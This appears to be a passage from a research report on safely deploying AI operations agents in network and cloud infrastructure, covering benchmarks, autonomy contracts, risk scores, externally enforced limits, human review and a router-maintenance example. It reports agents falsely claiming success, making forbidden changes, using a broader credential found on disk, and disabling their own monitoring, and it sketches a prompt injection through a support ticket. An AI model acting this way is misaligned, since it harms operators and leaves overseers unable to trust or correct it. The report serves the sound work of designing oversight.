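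Companies already sell operations agents, including AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent. According to Clark and colleagues, SREGym contributed to the releases of two others, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0. Devin Oncall's vendor promises in its slogan that the agent will answer alerts first and bring in a person when needed, but the slogan doesn't specify which changes the agent may make before anyone approves them.

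*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) finds a similar gap in open-source tools such as K8sGPT and HolmesGPT. Their reported accuracy typically comes from everyday use, without a comparison in which the language model is switched off. If a tool resolves 80% of incidents but its ordinary scripts would have resolved 75% without the model, the model adds only five percentage points.

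The incidents at AWS and PocketOS don't provide a failure rate either, because the public accounts describe harmful deletions but not how many changes the same agents had made without trouble.

### Whether speed makes up for mistakes

The main safety argument for agents is that they can shorten outages. In Incident-Arena, agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In SREGym, the average time to repair a failure ranged from 6 to 22 minutes, counting runs that hit the time limit as 30 minutes. Agents can also start work immediately in the middle of the night and read hundreds of log entries without tiring.

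Whether this helps depends on the cost of failed attempts. Suppose an engineer always repairs an outage in h minutes. An agent tries first, takes a minutes and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the engineer takes over but needs c extra minutes to notice the failure and undo the agent's changes. The agent shortens the average outage if

a + (1 − p)(h + c) < h.

With a = 5, p = 0.6 and h = 30, the left side is 17 + 0.4c, so the agent helps if c is less than 32.5 minutes. If the agent reports failure immediately and has changed little, c may be close to zero, and the average outage falls to about 17 minutes. If it falsely reports success and nobody checks for an hour, the average rises to 41 minutes. False reports of success can therefore cancel the benefit of the agent's speed. The five benchmarks provide no estimate of c because they don't have an engineer take over when the agent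 fails.

The argument from speed is weaker for planned changes. When an agent reroutes traffic before maintenance, there is no outage to shorten, so acting faster gains little. A mistake, however, can cause an outage.

Agents may also be more thorough than busy engineers, but more checking was not always associated with better results. In Incident-Arena, agents that made fewer than five read-only checks after completing the reference solution passed 63% of the time, compared with 52% for those that made nine or more. The extra checks may not have caused the lower pass rate, since an agent may keep checking when something still seems wrong.

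Few tests compare agents with people, and the results tables of these five benchmarks contain no scores for human operators. Fu and colleagues cite a comparison from DBA-Bench, a 2026 test on live PostgreSQL databases. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. This is strong evidence that experts were far ahead on those tasks, but the test covers only one kind of database and no network changes.

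Production records are not directly comparable with these benchmark results. At the Dutch bank ING, about 2.4% of changes caused a serious incident, far below the failure rate of any agent in these benchmarks. But most of ING's changes were presumably routine, while benchmark designers choose tasks that agents find difficult. ING's figure also counts changes that caused new incidents, whereas a failed benchmark run often means that the agent did not fix an existing fault.

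## Deciding which changes an agent may make unattended

In the benchmarks, agents that repaired most faults also made forbidden changes and announced success too early, so an operator can't rely on an average score to decide which changes to leave to an agent. The operator has to decide separately for each kind of change, based on how much harm a bad one could do and what would stop it.

### A contract for each level of autonomy

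Bilal and colleagues propose an "operational assurance contract", in which an agent's duties grow with its powers. They write the contract for autonomy level k as

Cₖ = (Tₖ, Rₖ, Gₖ, Uₖ, Bₖ).

Tₖ is the set of tools the agent may use, Rₖ the evidence it must collect, Gₖ the gates it cannot bypass, Uₖ the duties for rollout, rollback and audit, and Bₖ the budgets. The table gives a shortened version of the four levels.

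| Level | Tools | Evidence | Gates | Rollout, rollback and audit | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Search and summarise | Sources and their age | Removal of secrets, required citations | Log of queries | Tool calls |
| Analyst | Also run diagnostic queries | Competing explanations and tests of each | No unsupervised changes | Report that includes rejected explanations | Time to diagnose |
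| Limited executor | Also draft changes and carry out approved types | Preconditions, risk estimate, proof that rollback is ready | Policy and invariant checks | Staged rollout, rollback plan, signed record | Risk and time |
| Closed-loop controller | Act continuously within a narrow range | Continuous monitoring, evidence of recovery | Strict limits on actions, automatic rollback | Signed action log, regular audits | Frequency and risk of actions |

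An auditor can use a run's log to check that the run followed the contract, without judging whether the agent reasoned well. The log must contain the required evidence and show that the run stayed within the budgets and that every executed change passed its gate.

Budgets also force an agent to stop, but only if every step uses some of them. Bilal and colleagues point out that their procedure might never end if the agent kept producing empty plans, because an empty plan makes no tool calls. A time limit enforced by another program stops the agent even in that case.

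One agent can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. Switching traffic to another copy of a front end that stores no data is usually low-risk, so an operator might leave it entirely to the agent. Changing which copy of a database accepts writes can disrupt how data is ordered or stored, so the same agent might only draft a plan for that change.

### The evidence behind each level

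The contract is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. To find out how much evidence supports each level, Bilal and colleagues searched 16 groups of sources for work published between January 2020 and August 2026, and added older foundational work. They found 4,886 records, assessed 585 full texts and kept 185 as evidence. Only 28 of these test a language model on network or cloud operations. Most of the others describe conventional mechanisms, such as verifiers, or results from other fields. Thirteen of the 28 are working systems, and the rest are benchmarks, frameworks and safety tests.

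| Level | Systems | Where the researchers evaluated them |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | 1 | Connected to production |
| Analyst | 7 | Five connected to production, one in a controlled setting, one early live prototype |
| Limited executor | 5 | One operational case, four in controlled settings |
| Closed-loop controller | 0 | |

None of the five limited executors went through the full chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback, so an operator who lets an agent execute changes today is combining parts that researchers have tested separately.

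The review has weaknesses. The team didn't have two people screen each record independently, and companies may run systems they have never described in public. Thirteen systems are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they do show that the agents with the most power have the least published support.

### Sorting changes by risk

Bilal and colleagues suggest a simple score for a proposed change Δ:

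Risk(Δ) = α Blast(Δ) + β Novelty(Δ) + γ (1 − Coverage(Δ)).

Blast estimates how much the change could affect, Novelty how far it departs from changes known to be safe, and Coverage how well the available tests exercise the settings it touches. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ. The gate lets the change through only if it passes the policy and invariant checks and its score is below the limit for the agent's level.

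Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1, all the weights are 1 and the limit is 0.8.

| Change | Blast | Novelty | Coverage | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain one of several routers, as many times before | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Agent may proceed |
| Install a new kind of filter on one router | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 | Ask a person |
| Apply a familiar, fully tested setting to 70% of users | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | Agent may proceed |

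The last row shows the danger of adding the terms. Familiarity and good tests offset a very large blast radius, although a familiar setting can still fail. A cap on the blast radius that no score can override would stop this change. The formula also ignores whether the operator can undo the change, so the policy needs a list of irreversible actions that always go to a person for review.

A cap also has to apply to the total an agent has changed recently, not only to each change. Otherwise, an agent that may alter 1% of the servers at a time can alter all of them in a hundred steps. Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker of this kind for address withdrawals.

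### Enforcing the limits outside the agent

An instruction such as "change only this router" doesn't limit an agent whose credentials work on every router. He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, start from the assumption that errors or attackers will sometimes take over an agent's reasoning, and try to contain the damage. Under their protocol, an agent on Amazon's cloud never changes anything with standing credentials:

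1. The agent submits a proposal, such as shutting down a virtual machine that it believes nobody uses.
2. OpenKedge looks up the machine's current dependencies and traffic in AWS's own records.
3. A policy engine approves the proposal, rejects it or refers it to a person.
4. An approved proposal becomes an execution contract (a, r, t), which fixes the permitted action a, the resource r and the period t.
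5. AWS issues a short-lived credential that allows only that action on that resource.
6. OpenKedge records the proposal, the context, the decision, the contract and the outcome in a cryptographically linked log.

The policies are short rules. One forbids an agent from changing a setting that a person changed within the past hour, unless the agent's trust score is at least 0.8. A rule like this could stop an agent from undoing an engineer's emergency repair.

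He and Yu's evidence on infrastructure comes from simulated scenarios. In one, an agent proposed shutting down a machine it wrongly considered unused, and in another it proposed shrinking a cluster during heavy traffic. The policy engine blocked both changes. The records it consulted contained the relevant facts, so the scenarios don't show how it would handle an unrecorded dependency, such as a monthly report that runs from another company's servers. In a separate load test, policy checks averaged 11 milliseconds, which is negligible next to an agent's planning time.

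He and Yu also argue formally that every change in the log belongs to an approved contract. This limits the agent to approved changes, but the policies still have to be written by hand, and a harmful change can be approved if a rule is missing.

Conditions can change between the policy check and the write, so the write still needs a commit guard. The agent's credential may also expire partway through a change, so the program that performs rollbacks needs its own credential, which the agent cannot use.

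All of this fails if the agent can find a broader credential elsewhere, as the one at PocketOS did. Operators have to remove such credentials from every file and machine the agent can read.

### What the agent must not control

A check adds protection only if it can catch mistakes that the agent misses. Suppose an agent misjudges 1% of its changes, and an independent check misses a tenth of those mistakes. One change in 1,000 is then both wrong and approved. If the check relies on the agent's own account of the system, it may repeat every mistake, which would raise the rate to one in 100.

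The agent shouldn't supply the evidence to the gate that approves its changes. If it reports that a router carries no traffic, the gate should read the traffic counters itself. Agents can't be relied on even to copy a number, since some models gave a commit guard the wrong version numbers. Where possible, the gate should also compare several kinds of measurement, though Bilal and colleagues warn that related sensors can agree and still be wrong.

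Tickets, chat messages and log entries need similar caution because outsiders can influence their text. An attacker who can't log in to a router might write "approved: disable the firewall" in a support ticket and hope the agent obeys. The agent can use such text to decide what to investigate, but permission to make a change has to come from the policy.

The agent shouldn't write its own invariants. It may suggest new ones, but a person must adopt them before the agent proposes a change that depends on them. The agent's credentials should not allow it to edit the policies or the verifier.

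Monitoring needs the same protection, because automatic rollback depends on it. If an agent silences an alert to finish a task, a failing change may look healthy. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). When maintenance requires silencing an alert, a separate program can do that for a named device and a fixed period.

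### What human reviewers catch

Human reviewers stop many bad actions but also approve many. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved between 40% and 67% of the prompts they saw for actions that exceeded what the agent was supposed to do, depending on the condition. People working with permission policies had the highest approval rate, but they saw only the actions that the policies had referred to them, so the policies may not have made them less careful.

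Reviewers decide better when they can see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

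*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studied approval screens and found that most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the relevant evidence. When the screen also stated the action's consequence, reviewers approved even fewer unsafe actions and decided faster, though the size of this second effect is very uncertain. For a network change, "edge-2 will carry no traffic, and the other two routers will carry 45 gigabits per second each" is more useful to a reviewer than "set the weight of four links to 65,535".

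A program other than the agent should write the summary for reviewers from the verifier's results and link to the evidence, because a wrong summary could mislead reviewers more than no summary. Bilal and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a bundle of the exact change, its preconditions, the completed checks, the canary plan and the rollback conditions.

The number of approval requests matters as much as their content. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. In an eight-hour shift, the first reviewer could spend 96 minutes on each request and the second less than one. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. An engineer who has approved the same action 200 times therefore doesn't necessarily consider it safe.

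*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft wants agents to refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, dropping volume targets, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. A reviewer who refuses everything doesn't solve the problem, because engineers will look for a way around the review.

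Most of this evidence concerns coding assistants and general-purpose agents. Bilal and colleagues found no long-term study of how people supervise operations agents, so we don't know how well an engineer reviews an agent's router changes after a year of sound proposals.

### When waiting for approval costs too much

During an outage, a review can cost more than it saves. Let p be the chance that the agent's proposed repair is harmful, q the chance that a reviewer stops a harmful one, and L the extra loss it would cause. Let w be the wait in minutes and H the cost of each minute of outage. If the reviewer never blocks a good repair, waiting is worthwhile when

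pqL > wH.

Suppose 5% of proposed repairs are harmful, each harmful repair would cause $1 million in additional damage, and reviewers stop half of them. Review then saves an average of $25,000 per proposed repair. If the outage costs $10,000 a minute and the engineer on call takes 15 minutes to respond, waiting costs $150,000, so the agent should go ahead. If a harmful repair would instead destroy data worth $100 million, review saves an average of $2.5 million, so the agent should wait.

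An operator can approve certain emergency actions before an outage, such as restarting a service that stores no data or returning to the previous release. The usual caps and automatic checks still apply to these actions. For any other action, the agent should treat no response from the reviewer as a refusal.

The agent should also hand control to a person when it makes no progress. Prototypes built by Yang and colleagues sometimes repeated the same failed steps, and the team proposes runtime checks that raise an alarm and return control to a person. The team also wants engineers to keep their ordinary interfaces so that they can take over at any time.

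In planned maintenance, H is close to zero, so a review costs little more than the reviewer's time.

### Taking a router out of service

This invented example combines these controls. A datacenter connects to the outside world through three routers, edge-1, edge-2 and edge-3, each of which can carry 100 gigabits per second (Gbps). Edge-2 needs a new part, and an engineer requests the work for 02:00 to 04:00, when traffic should peak at 90 Gbps. Either of the other routers could carry this alone, so the service would survive if one of them failed during the repair.

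| Step | Input | Check | Who checks | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Ticket with the router, the work and the window | The router exists, and the requester may order work on it | Change-management program | The name matches no router, or several |
| 2. Plan | The agent's target and draft plan, the network layout, the traffic forecast | Every transient state satisfies the invariants, no other routes change, and the load fits even if another router fails | Verifier and capacity planner | A check fails or doesn't finish |
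| 3. Policy | The checked plan, and live data that the gate reads itself | No conflicting change, blast radius within the cap, and a way to reach edge-2 once it is drained | Policy gate | There is a conflict, or no such access |
| 4. Approval, if the risk score exceeds the limit | The review bundle | The consequence is acceptable and rollback is ready | An engineer who didn't request the work | The engineer refuses or doesn't answer |
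| 5. Drain | The approved plan and a credential for edge-2, valid until 02:30 | The other routers are healthy before each command, and load and packet loss stay within limits afterwards | Execution program and monitoring system | A router is unhealthy or a limit is exceeded |
| 6. Confirmation | Traffic counters on neighbouring devices | Edge-2 has carried no user traffic for five minutes | Monitoring system | Any user traffic remains |
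| 7. Repair | Work order | The serial number matches, and the new part starts correctly | Technician | The number differs, or the part doesn't start |
| 8. Return | Edge-2's actual configuration, fresh live data and a new credential | The configuration matches the record, the plan for restoring traffic passes steps 2 and 3, and each stage is healthy | Verifier, policy gate and health gate | A check fails, in which case edge-2 stays drained or is drained again |
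| 9. Closure | The live state and the records | They agree, and the maintenance marker is gone | Reconciliation program | A difference remains |

In step 2, the agent asks for the result "edge-2 carries no traffic", and a planning tool such as Snowcap or Chameleon finds a safe order for the commands. A drain like this has a low risk score, so the plan skips step 4. In step 5, the execution program, not the agent, sends the commands.

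A service like Statesman can keep other programs from making conflicting changes during the drain. If another router develops a hardware fault just after the execution program has checked it, the spare capacity covers the loss.

Suppose that at 02:10 the counters still show 0.2 Gbps passing through edge-2. Step 6 fails, so the technician isn't allowed to start. The agent finds an old fixed route on a neighbouring switch but can't remove it, because its credential covers only edge-2. It submits a second proposal, which starts again at step 2. The policy gate refers the proposal to the engineer on call because the agent has never changed that kind of route. If nobody has answered by 02:30, the execution program uses its rollback credential to return traffic to edge-2, and the agent asks for another window. Users notice nothing, because edge-2 has been working throughout.

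Once the technician removes the old part, the operator can no longer return traffic to edge-2 quickly. The policy gate should therefore recheck the other two routers just before step 7, and postpone the repair if either has developed a fault since the drain.

A script could perform a routine drain just as well. The agent is more useful for interpreting a loosely worded ticket or tracing the last 0.2 Gbps of traffic, and neither task requires permission to change anything. The reconciliation program, not the agent, decides when the job is finished. In step 9, it closes the ticket only after comparing the records with the live network.
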